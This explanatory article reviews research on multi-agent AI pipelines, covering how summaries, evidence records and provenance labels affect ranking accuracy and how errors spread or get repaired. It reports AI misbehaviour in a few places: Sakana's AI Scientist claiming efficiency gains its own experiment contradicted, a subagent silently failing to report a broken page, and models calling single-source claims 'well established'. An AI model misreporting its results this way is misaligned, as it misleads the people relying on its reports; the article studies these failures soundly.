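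The documents were also short. GPT-4o could read a whole patient record, and the researchers had cut the FinanceBench filings, which average about 120,000 tokens, down to the part around the answer. So the experiment doesn't test whether splitting helps when sources are too long for the model's context window. But on LongHealth, a summary beat the full text by four points even though the full text fitted comfortably.

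The paper's examples show how the three kinds of compressor error (a wrong answer, no answer and missing details) arise:

- One question asked when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease. The record mentioned a heart attack in 1989, but the summary gave October 1995, the date of other diagnoses.
- Another asked about a heart procedure in May 1995. The record listed it under "Other Diagnoses", and the summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead.
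- A third asked where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary named the brain and lymph nodes but reduced the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone to "multiple metastases".

A summary of pump suppliers could go wrong in the same ways. It could give last year's price, omit a recall mentioned in a footnote, or reduce four specific faults to "some reported problems". That phrase would be hard for a ranking agent to score because it might cover anything from a loose label to a cracked housing.

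He and colleagues also built a simple research system. The predictor wrote eight search queries for each task, compressors searched and summarised the results, and the predictor then wrote a report. With a 3B compressor, the system scored 99% as high as a GPT-4o system that read the uncompressed search results, for 26% of the fees for hosted models. The score, which the paper calls accuracy, covered comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability on 20 tasks, so a fluent report with a wrong price could score well. The fees exclude the cost of web searches and of the computers that ran the compressors.

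### Measuring how much a summary keeps

Marking answers works only if someone has already written the questions and the correct answers. He and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that needs neither, and chose the mutual information between the documents, X, and their summaries, Z. By definition,

I(X; Z) = E[ln(p(z | x) / p(z))]

where p(z | x) is the probability that the compressor writes summary z when it reads document x, and p(z) is the probability that it writes z when it reads a document picked at random. A language model can calculate p(z | x), since it assigns a probability to every token. Nobody can calculate p(z) exactly, because that would mean averaging over every possible document.

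The estimator replaces this impossible average with a small one:

1. Take N documents and have the compressor write M summaries of each.
2. For each summary, calculate its probability given the document it came from.
3. Calculate its probability given each of the N documents in turn, and take the mean.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3 and take the logarithm.
5. Average over all N × M summaries.

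Suppose N is 3 and the documents describe pump suppliers A, B and C. The probabilities here are invented, and real ones are far smaller. A detailed summary of A's page has a probability of 0.008 given A's page and 0.0005 given each of the others. The mean is 0.003, so the ratio of the first probability to the mean is 2.67 and its logarithm is 0.98. A vague summary, such as "the supplier has a good reputation", has probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002 given the pages of A, B and C. The mean is still 0.003, but the ratio is 1.33 and its logarithm is 0.29. The vague summary scores lower because it would fit any of the three suppliers.

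The score can't exceed ln N. The mean over N documents includes the summary's own document, so the mean is at least p(z | x) / N and the ratio is at most N. With three suppliers the ceiling is 1.10 nats, which the detailed summary nearly reaches. The researchers used 20 documents, so their ceiling was about 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits. The estimator must understate any true value above the ceiling, although they describe it as unbiased. On FinanceBench, scores had already levelled off with 3B compressors, and from that point the measure can't be used to distinguish a good compressor from a better one.

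A summary can get the maximum score just by identifying its document, whatever else it omits. "Supplier A, founded in 1987" might score close to the maximum without giving the buyer any information about pumps. He and colleagues reduce this problem by requesting summaries that address a question, Q, and conditioning every probability on Q. Errors remain a problem, because a false date can identify a document as well as a true one. The estimator targets I(X; Z), which by the data processing inequality is an upper limit on I(T; Z), the information the summary provides about the truth.

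Dividing by the length of the summary gives the information per token:

R = I(X; Z | Q) / L

where L is the number of tokens. The 7B Qwen compressor conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5B version. Its summaries were also 4.6 times as concise, so most of the improvement came from brevity, and the total information rose by only about a fifth (though the ceiling may hide some of the gain). On a set of web pages, summaries with more mutual information made the correct answers less surprising to a separate model, with a correlation of −0.84 between mutual information and perplexity, a measure of surprise.

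A team could use the estimator to flag problems with its own rankings. If the summaries of A, B and C score low, they are almost interchangeable, and the ranking agent has little basis for putting one supplier first. A high score is much weaker evidence that the summaries are good.

### Newer tests of cheap readers

The models in those experiments are several generations old, but cheap readers still do well with current models. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-Sol delegating its searches to Qwen3.8-27B, a model that runs on one workstation graphics card. The pair answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, the same number as GPT-6.1-Sol alone, and spending on the large model fell to 41% of what it was when that model worked alone. That figure excludes the cost of running the small model, which handled about 194 calls per question. The savings were greatest where searches returned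 whole documents, as they do on the web.

Gu and Lin report times only for coding, where delegation made long tasks slower, with a median of 38 minutes with the helper and 25 without it. Running a small model on one's own hardware saves money, but parallel reading saves time only if the hardware is fast enough.

Evidence on whether the reader's size matters is more mixed. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired an 8B lead agent with subagents of 1.7B, 8B and 32B on GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools such as web search. The scores were 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 respectively when the lead reasoned step by step, and 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 when it did not. The size of the readers made almost no difference once the lead agent's reasoning improved, which is close to the reverse of the earlier result. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026)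 also found a small effect on GAIA, where replacing a 14B summariser with GPT-5 raised accuracy from 60.1% to 62.1%.

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) found that the choice of summariser had a large effect on 25 coding tasks. An agent that summarised its own work solved 53.3%, but it solved only 37.3% with a 9B model as the summariser and 28.0% with a 12B model from another family. The larger summariser did worse, which fits He and colleagues' finding that a compressor's family matters more than its size. When the system combined summaries with a second compression method, the weaker summarisers lowered the solve rate by at most about five percentage points.

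One likely reason for the disagreement is that some of these systems let the stronger model recover from a bad report. Żywot and colleagues' lead agent can assign another subtask. In Gu and Lin's system, each report comes with quoted evidence, code looks up each quotation in the cited document, and the large model can run its own search. In He and colleagues' main experiments, the predictor received one summary and could not ask for more. When they let a predictor ask the compressor for more, it gained information from a second round but not from a third.

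In a strict ranking pipeline, the ranking agent also can't go back to the researcher agent for more information, so a weak researcher will probably do more damage there than in the newer systems. Letting the ranking agent ask one follow-up question may be cheaper than paying for a better researcher.

### From one answer to a ranking

Most of these tests ask for one answer, and the agent can stop when it finds it. A ranking of three suppliers on three criteria needs nine facts, and all the facts on one criterion have to measure the same thing. If an agent gets each fact right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all nine right 63% of the time. With twenty suppliers and five criteria, it will get all 100 right less than 1% of the time. Many of those errors won't change the order, but a good score on LongHealth is little help in predicting how many errors there will be.

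Tests that ask agents to fill in tables come closer. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty web agents on listing every member of a set, such as the low-cost airlines that fly in Korea, and looking up several facts about each. They typically found the members but not the facts. One agent's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong entries, was 92.8 for the list but 53.7 for complete, correct rows. More searching and spending did not close the gap. Agents usually got dates and names right and failed most often on open-ended text, so they would probably get a supplier's delivery date right more often than a description of its reliability.

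Splitting can help a great deal with tables like these. *Web2BigTable* (2026) describes a task to list papers from two organisations. Single agents found fewer than 30 rows and scored below 40% on individual entries, while a system that gave each organisation its own workers, and used another to check dates, scored 94%. But this is a single case reported by the system's own developers. In a later comparison on the tables in *SearchOS-V1* (2026), the same system scored 68.1 for individual entries, a plain single agent scored 74.8, and that paper's new multi-agent system scored 76.9. Splitting the work therefore does not reliably improve results by itself.

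*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a supplier scorecard. Each question required the same fact about several items, such as the economic growth of four countries or the release years of five books. The test compared a single agent that searched for everything itself with a lead agent that sent each item to a subagent with its own context. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, all four now well behind the best. The table gives their average accuracy on facts from before and after their training data ended.

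| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Lead agent must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Lead agent may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The split systems did worse on newer facts even though they had a larger total search budget. GPT-5's score on recent economic growth fell from 0.89 to 0.35 when it had to delegate. In the logged runs, the handoff caused several kinds of problems. One lead agent mistook the novel *The Calamity Club* for a film and sent its subagent to find the release year. A subagent that couldn't open a World Bank page didn't report the failure, so the lead kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Another lead rejected a subagent's date for a book because it recalled a different one.

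No question covered more than five items, so a single agent's context stayed fairly short and splitting the work had little benefit to offset the drawbacks of the handoff. With sixty suppliers to compare, splitting could do better than a single agent. Still, buyers usually need newer facts, such as current prices and recent recalls, and delegation did worst on those.

Rankings also only partly meet Anthropic's criteria for using several agents. The company recommends splitting work that agents can do independently and warns against splitting work when they all need the same context. An agent can read about A's pumps without knowing about B's, but the two sets of findings have to be comparable. The brief can help by fixing the measure, unit and period before any agent searches, for example "failures per thousand operating hours, 2024 to 2026".

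How a team divides the research also affects the results. An agent assigned to one supplier is more likely to find that A sells a separate model for salt water. An agent assigned to one criterion is more likely to apply a single definition of reliability to all the suppliers, and to detect when B's figure comes from a different kind of test.

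## The case for passing labelled claims instead of prose

In a third design, research and ranking stay separate, but the researcher agent passes on a list of claims instead of a page of prose. Each claim comes with its source, the passage that supports it, its support status (such as measured or merely asserted by the seller) and the number of independent origins behind it. The ranking agent's input is still short, but it keeps details that prose tends to lose, such as the "should" in a manufacturer's claim.

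### One evidence record

An evidence record is a structured entry with fixed fields. The record behind supplier A's reliability score might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A's pumps should run for five years without major repairs under suitable conditions |
| Criterion | Reliability (weight 0.5) |
| Source | Manufacturer's product page |
| Supporting passage | "Under suitable conditions, the pumps should run for five years without major repairs." |
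| Support status | Asserted by the manufacturer; no test or field data found |
| Pages that repeat it | Distributor's catalogue, trade directory, blog |
| Independent origins | 1 |
| Still unknown | Whether "suitable conditions" include salt water |

A prose summary could reduce all this to "three sources confirm five years without major repairs", which would justify an 8. With the record, the ranking agent has grounds for a lower score, and even a slightly lower one would put B first. If the score stays at 8, the buyer can still see that A's first place depends on one sentence from the seller, and can ask for failure data before ordering.

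Support status and the number of origins need separate fields, because the number of origins doesn't show how good the evidence is. A claim can have three independent origins that are all guesses, or a single origin that is good evidence, such as a careful laboratory test.

Counting origins requires a definition of them. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) prompts a judging model to identify where each source's support for the claim ultimately comes from, and calls this the source's "evidence root". Reposts share a root, as do pages that republish the same press release or datasheet, while separate measurements, interviews and datasets have separate roots. By this definition, the catalogue, the directory and the blog add no origin beyond the manufacturer's page, but a repair firm's own log of breakdowns would be a second origin.

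### Why a log of actions is not enough

Logging everything the agents did and leaving the summary as prose would take less work, but Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log doesn't make a result checkable. A log of the pump run would record that the researcher agent opened the blog and then wrote the summary, but not whether the five-year figure came from the blog, another page or the model's training.

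Their main example is The AI Scientist, Sakana's automated research system. One project was meant to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. The experiment raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system's paper still claimed improved efficiency. Although the logs recorded what had run, independent evaluators spent hours going through them and the code to reconstruct what the system had optimised for.

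Citations don't automatically solve this, because search tools often find pages by similarity of topic. A page about early failures in A's pumps is close in topic to the claim that A's pumps are reliable, so an agent may cite it in support of the claim it contradicts. Rasheed and colleagues therefore want typed links, which mark whether a source supports or contradicts a claim. They propose four measures:

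- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of claim–citation pairs in which the source really supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the output reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

Suppose nine of the ten claims in the pump summary have complete paths. Coverage is 0.9. If those nine claims cite twelve passages, and only nine of the passages support the claims that cite them, soundness is 0.75. If the sources disagree on two points and the summary mentions one of them, contradiction transparency is 0.5. High coverage with low soundness is the worrying combination, because the summary looks well sourced even though many of its citations don't support its claims.

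This is a position paper, and its evidence is mostly about failures in systems without such links, so it shows little about how much the links would help. The measures also would not detect the problem with supplier A. The catalogue, the directory and the blog all support the five-year claim, so soundness would be perfect even though the three pages are effectively one source.

Logs are still worth keeping. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and only a log would reveal that. Two quite different runs can also produce the same links between claims and evidence, so the links can't show how an agent worked. An auditor, or an algorithm that traces errors afterwards, needs both the logs and the links. In the 71 works they reviewed, Wang and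 colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain.

### What the W3C standard records

Developers can build on *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The model has three basic types, connected by relations: entities, such as a web page or a summary; activities, such as a search; and agents, meaning the people, organisations or software responsible. For the pump run, a PROV record can show that the writing activity used the blog page and generated the summary, and that the researcher agent was responsible for it.

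It can also state that one entity derives from another, and whether the derivation is a revision, a quotation or a use of a primary source. If the blog copied the manufacturer's page, the record would contain:

`wasDerivedFrom(blog_page, manufacturer_page, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])`

Counting independent origins requires this kind of link, but the standard leaves users to decide when one exists. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, an agent may open the trade directory and take nothing from it. W3C also accepts that people may disagree about what counts as a primary source.

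The PROV standard has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts". A valid record could therefore link A's reliability claim to a page that refutes it and not show the conflict. Teams can add such relations, since the standard allows extensions. PROV already has bundles, which let a record state who produced a piece of provenance and when. This is useful if a model assigned the labels, because the model may have got them wrong.

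### What copies do to confidence

The confidence that agreeing reports justify depends on how many separate origins they have. Suppose reports of a certain kind are right 65% of the time and a reader starts with even odds. One report justifies a probability of 65%. Three agreeing reports with independent errors justify 86%, but three copies of one report still justify only 65%. In simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a reader that assumed independence grew steadily more overconfident as reports from one origin multiplied, while one that allowed for the shared origin stayed close to calibrated.

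Real models fall somewhere between those two readers. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models discount exact repetitions, but rewording a claim can stop them from doing so. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three identical reports (not a significant rise) and 100% after three reports in different words. For the smaller model phi4, identical reports were enough to raise acceptance from 21% to 90%. Distributors, directories and bloggers usually reword a manufacturer's claim, so supplier A's pages seem closer to the reworded reports, which were the more persuasive kind.

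### How LaunderBench tests for shared origins

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) is the most thorough test of this problem. It studies "source-dependence citation laundering", in which a model presents a claim as established because many pages repeat it, although all of those pages depend on one weak source.

The study used 100 fictional claims in 20 subject areas, so that models couldn't know the answers from training. Each claim came with five web pages, marked to show which pages cited which. One claim gave the melting point of an invented alloy, Karneth bronze, as 924 °C. Four authoritative-looking pages stated the figure as fact, and all four cited the fifth, a blog by someone who melts scrap in a garage and described the number as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini replied that the figure was "well established" because multiple sources documented it. In other scenarios, the pages formed a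 single chain of citations, or two chains that looked separate but ended at the same page.

A model that treated every claim as doubtful would score perfectly on these claims, so Jiao and colleagues built matched controls for 96 of them. In each control, at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. For Karneth bronze, these included a laboratory report and a certified registry entry. A judge model then classified whether each answer presented the claim as established. Five human volunteers also labelled 72 of the answers, and the judge's classification on this point matched their majority label for all 72.

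The weak claims and their controls differ in more than their citations, because the origin page often makes it clear that the claim is weak. A second test removed that clue by using 100 pairs of five-page bundles with neutral wording. The two bundles in each pair had identical text and differed only in two citation links, so that the pages led back to one origin in one bundle and to two in the other. The table gives the percentage of claims that each of the twelve models called established.

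| Model | Weak origin | Sound control | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
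| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus seem to have solved the problem across all the columns. Haiku and Sonnet did well in the first two, but in the last two they accepted more than half of the single-origin claims once the origin page no longer sounded doubtful. When Jiao and colleagues added a line to the origin pages calling the figure a personal guess, no model accepted more than 4% of claims with either set of links. So every model in the panel responded to a disclaimer on the origin page, but most made little or no use of the citations.

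A manufacturer's product page contains no such admission, so supplier A resembles the neutral pages more than the garage blog. Newer leading models may well cope. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, accepted 18% of single-origin claims and 99% of two-origin claims. But many pipelines use cheap models for some steps, and the older cheap models tested here did badly.

### What a label adds to the summary

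Jiao and colleagues also ran a setup that closely resembled the two-agent pipeline. A model read the five pages and wrote a short briefing, then a fresh call to the same model answered the question from the briefing without seeing the pages. In a second version, the first model also filled in a record to go with the briefing. One field gave the source type: independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. In a third version, Claude Opus wrote both the briefing and the record. The table shows results for the 100 weak-origin claims.

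| Answering model | Recognised as weak when asked | Accepted from own prose | Accepted with own label added | Accepted with Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 claims as having weak origins, but 76 answers based on its prose called the claim established. Adding its own label cut that number to 3, which shows that the prose had left out a judgment the model could make. GPT-4o-mini gained much less because most of its labels were wrong. With Opus's labels, the four models together accepted none of the 400 weak claims and all 384 sound ones, so the labels didn't just make them more cautious.

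The format of the record made no difference, since the totals were identical when code turned the same record into one fixed English sentence. When Opus explained in prose how well grounded each claim was, the models again accepted none of the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones because Opus sometimes added caveats. So the benefit comes from passing on a decision that no model rewrites.

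Links were a poor substitute for a stated conclusion. In a smaller test with 30 weak claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 when given the complete citation graph, 6 when given the list of origin pages, and none when given the source type. Links let a person check the ranking, but a weak ranking agent may also need to be told explicitly that the three pages are one source.

### Records over longer chains

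Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether records also protect the wording of a claim. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and chose claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through a chain of five models. Each model had to write a concise, "verified" summary for the next, although none received new evidence. In the text-only chains, each model saw only the previous model's text. In the other chains, each model received and returned a record containing the claim, its support status, source, evidence and history.

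The chains used small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used one model five times, and a mixed chain used five different models in a fixed order. A separate language model compared each output with the original claim and counted the two as equivalent if each implied the other.

| | Same model, text only | Same model, records | Mixed, text only | Mixed, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
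| Equivalent after one stage | 74.73% | 98.07% | 93.53% | 100% |
| Equivalent after five stages | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Contradicted the original after five stages | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported share of the output after five stages | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The unsupported share is the proportion of factual statements in an output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported. A two-agent pipeline has one handoff, so the first row is the most relevant to it. In that row, the text-only same-model chains had changed about a quarter of the claims, and about two thirds of their total loss had already happened. The mixed chain did well at its first stage and deteriorated most at the fourth, when Mistral 7B took over and equivalence fell from 79.27% to 41.60%. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't show whether Mistral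 or its position caused the drop.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the models understood the labels. A model asked for a "verified summary" of a one-line claim is almost being asked to add something, whereas a model given a record can simply copy the claim field. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately, so the fixed format may account for most of the improvement. That would still help a ranking pipeline, where copying the manufacturer's wording is better than rewriting it. But these chains start with the claim already extracted, so they don't test the harder step of extracting the right claim from forty web pages.

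The models also damaged some of the records. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, only 64.6% of Mistral's outputs kept every provenance field intact. Ordinary code can carry the source, the passage and the history from one agent to the next without error, so there is little reason to have a model retype them. The records also did not stop an unsupported claim from passing through the whole chain with its meaning intact, so a separate check is needed to block or correct it.

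### When the labels are wrong

A ranking agent that relies on labels will also rely on wrong ones. Jiao and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4.1-mini as the labeller. It wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as having independent primary sources. The four answering models then accepted the claim in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 cases with a correct one. The models' perfect scores with Opus's labels therefore came from following instructions, and the pipeline was about as reliable as its labeller.

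Testing one labeller is easier than testing every agent that uses its labels, provided the test includes sound claims. Mistral 7B marked all 100 weak claims as weak, but it also rejected 95 of the 96 sound ones. Nine models labelled every claim correctly, including several cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet Gemini accepted 29% of the weak claims when it answered questions directly. Asking specifically where a claim comes from seems to prompt a check that the model otherwise skips.

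Some models have the opposite fault and ignore correct labels. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three identical reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting any of the false claims. Phi4 still accepted 82% of them and Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) accepted 74%, and neither rate differed significantly from the model's rate without the note. Those models could see the repeated reports, while the answering models in LaunderBench saw only a briefing and a record. The LaunderBench label was also stronger, since it described the origin as unverified as well as shared. A team that gives its ranking agent both the records and the pages can't assume that the agent will give the records more weight.

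### From one claim to a scorecard

Each LaunderBench handoff carried one claim, but a scorecard needs many, and these can depend on each other. If option A's reliability, cost and delivery figures all come from the same brochure, each of the three records will correctly show one origin, but only comparing them will show that A's entire total depends on that brochure. Code could group the records by origin, provided each origin has a consistent identifier.

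The tests also measured only whether an answer called a claim established. A ranking agent that reads "asserted by the manufacturer, one origin" still has to decide whether to give A an 8, a 7 or a 5, and neither LaunderBench nor Cao and Dou's experiment shows how well models do that.

### Finding out who copied whom

LaunderBench also states which page cites which. Real web pages often don't, so a researcher agent has to work it out from links, quotations, publication dates and similar wording, any of which may be missing or misleading.

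Metales and colleagues tested how well similar wording identifies copied news articles. Their software compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the copies' partners. In a test with known copies, the software found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had paraphrased. It also missed rewrites by two other models. A second method, which looks for names that are new to the later article, recognised most of the language models' rewrites but only 17% of the cases in which real articles drew on the same source.

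Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled, 27 were false matches that shared only standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing text that appeared in many articles fixed most of these errors. Product catalogues also contain a lot of standard text, so software that counts suppliers' sources would need a similar step.

A weak model may not benefit from seeing a page that exposes a claim's origin. Jiao and colleagues collected ten real cases in which an unsourced Wikipedia edit had spread to other sites. Given only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented seven of the ten as established. Adding the original edit left the number at seven, apparently because the model treated the edit as one more source that agreed. A page explaining where the claim came from reduced the number to one. Claude Opus accepted at most one claim, but it sometimes recalled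 the debunking from training.

Suppose, though, that the researcher agent traces every origin correctly. A bare count can still mislead, because reports with a shared source may each add something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

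k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three exact copies (ρ = 1) are worth one report, and three unrelated tests (ρ = 0) are worth three. If a laboratory runs three tests of A's pumps on the same rig and ρ is 0.5, they are worth 1.5.

Shao and colleagues gave current models three reports from each of two sources, with each report right 65% of the time, and told them to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports erred independently. Their answers were further from the correct probability than without the instruction, because the rule discarded good evidence. When the reports were exact copies, the rule gave the correct probability. A record of the laboratory's results should therefore state how the results are related as well as how many there are, for example "three tests, one rig".

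## Whether errors grow along the chain, and where checks catch them

An evidence record preserves wrong claims just as well as right ones. Real pipelines often break the assumptions behind an argument made by many people who build them, that such mistakes multiply and make a chain of fairly reliable steps unreliable as a whole.

### The multiplication argument

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the argument in its usual form. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 10 steps without a mistake 90.4% of the time, but 100 steps only 36.6% of the time. In general, if each of n claims has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

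1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A summary with 20 claims and an error rate of 5% therefore has a 64% chance of containing an error.

The ranking can still be correct when the summary contains errors. If only two of the 20 claims decide which supplier comes first, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The risk of a wrong ranking is lower still, because a mistake changes the order only if it favours the wrong supplier and is larger than the gap between the suppliers' scores.

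For a chain of agents, the formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that every agent has the same error rate, and that any single error spoils the final output, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). If later agents can repair some errors, the formula gives only what the paper calls a "coarse upper bound".

Researchers can also easily fit the formula to a result after the fact. In *Less Is More* (2026), a tool-using agent correctly answered 25.0% of questions about program code, compared with 58.3% for a simpler design. The paper suggests compounding as the cause, since 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% success over the agent's average of 4.8 steps. But the agent's 25% score would require about 75% accuracy per step. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate the effect experimentally.

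### Errors with a common cause

Suppose the 20 claims come from four web pages, five from each, and a bad page makes all five of its claims wrong. If each page has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance of any error in the summary is 18.5% instead of 64%. The average number of wrong claims is still one, but errors now occur in groups of five.

Whether this helps or hurts a ranking depends on which claims are wrong together. If the researcher agent misreads a test standard and overrates the reliability of all three pump suppliers by one point, correcting the mistake lowers every total by 0.5 and doesn't change the order. If A's brochure inflates each of A's three scores by 0.15, correcting all three lowers A's total to 7.05, behind B's 7.1, but correcting only one leaves A ahead.

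Adding agents that vote does little to correct shared mistakes, because voting can remove only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that agents that inherit the same wrong source may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly distinguishes errors that vary between answers from systematic errors, which recur each time a model answers.

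In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent workflows, each built with three Qwen models in turn, on questions that require facts from several documents. They planted factual errors either in the input that all the agents shared or in one agent's input. An error in the shared input cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input cut it by about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents still had a clean copy.

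A strict two-agent pipeline probably resembles the first case, even though only one agent makes the mistake, because the other agent has no correct copy of the information.

### Errors that later agents repair, and errors that never matter

Many errors don't stop a run from succeeding. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a model to look for local errors in 1,828 logged runs of multi-agent systems, and found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs. They also classified what happened to each of the 3,044 errors. The agent that made the error fixed it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A managing agent intervened in 9.8%. Another agent of equal rank repaired only 1.4%, and 17.6% were passed on unrepaired. Most of the rest were trivial.

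So most errors that get fixed are fixed by the agent that made them, before it passes on its work. That is encouraging for a researcher agent that can reopen a page, but less so for a pipeline that relies on the ranking agent to correct the researcher's errors.

The study most often cited on repair by later agents is Barrak's (2025) *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, which tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees that answer and solves the question, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and recorded how often each later agent corrected a wrong answer or changed a right answer to a wrong one.

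| Model and role | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude as critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o as executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini as executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini as critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from the study that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. But the percentages in the study's table appear to be shares of all questions, including those with no error to correct. They also match whole numbers of AGIEval questions (the 10.01% is 79 of 789), so they probably exclude the other two exams. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its runs, Claude as executor received about 160 wrong answers and corrected about half.

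The published accuracies allow a second check. With GPT-4o as the planner, they imply these totals:

| Exam | Planner wrong | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (standardised tests) | 213 of 526 | 84 |
| PythonIO (programming) | 28 of 254 | 15 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 162 of 566 | 136 |

The later agents removed about half or more of the errors on two of the exams, but only a sixth on LogiQA. They corrected few errors when the planner was already the strongest model. With Gemini as the planner on AGIEval, the number of wrong answers fell only from 58 to 57.

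Barrak concludes that most unrecoverable failures begin with the planner. This result was likely from the start, because Barrak attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three agents are wrong, even on a question that each would have failed alone. Barrak also credits a structured handoff with large gains, such as a rise in accuracy from 61.42% to 97.64% on PythonIO for three copies of Claude. But Claude's first answer in the structured version was already right 96% of the time, so most of that gain came before any handoff.

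Above all, every agent in these chains saw the question and could work out the answer itself, but a ranking agent that hasn't seen a manufacturer's page can't tell whether that manufacturer's pumps last five years.

Even when agents have evidence of an error, they don't always correct it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The decisive error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the system changed its next action without correcting the false belief behind it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

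### The Hallucination Snowball study

Singh and Pawar (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that an error becomes harder to detect at each handoff. Of the four agents in their pipeline, only the researcher sees the company filings. It extracts figures from them, an analyst uses the figures to calculate changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency.

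Software altered 346 figures across 140 questions right after the researcher's step, shifting amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's illustration, a company's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst then reports an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chains, and the reviewer praises the reasoning.

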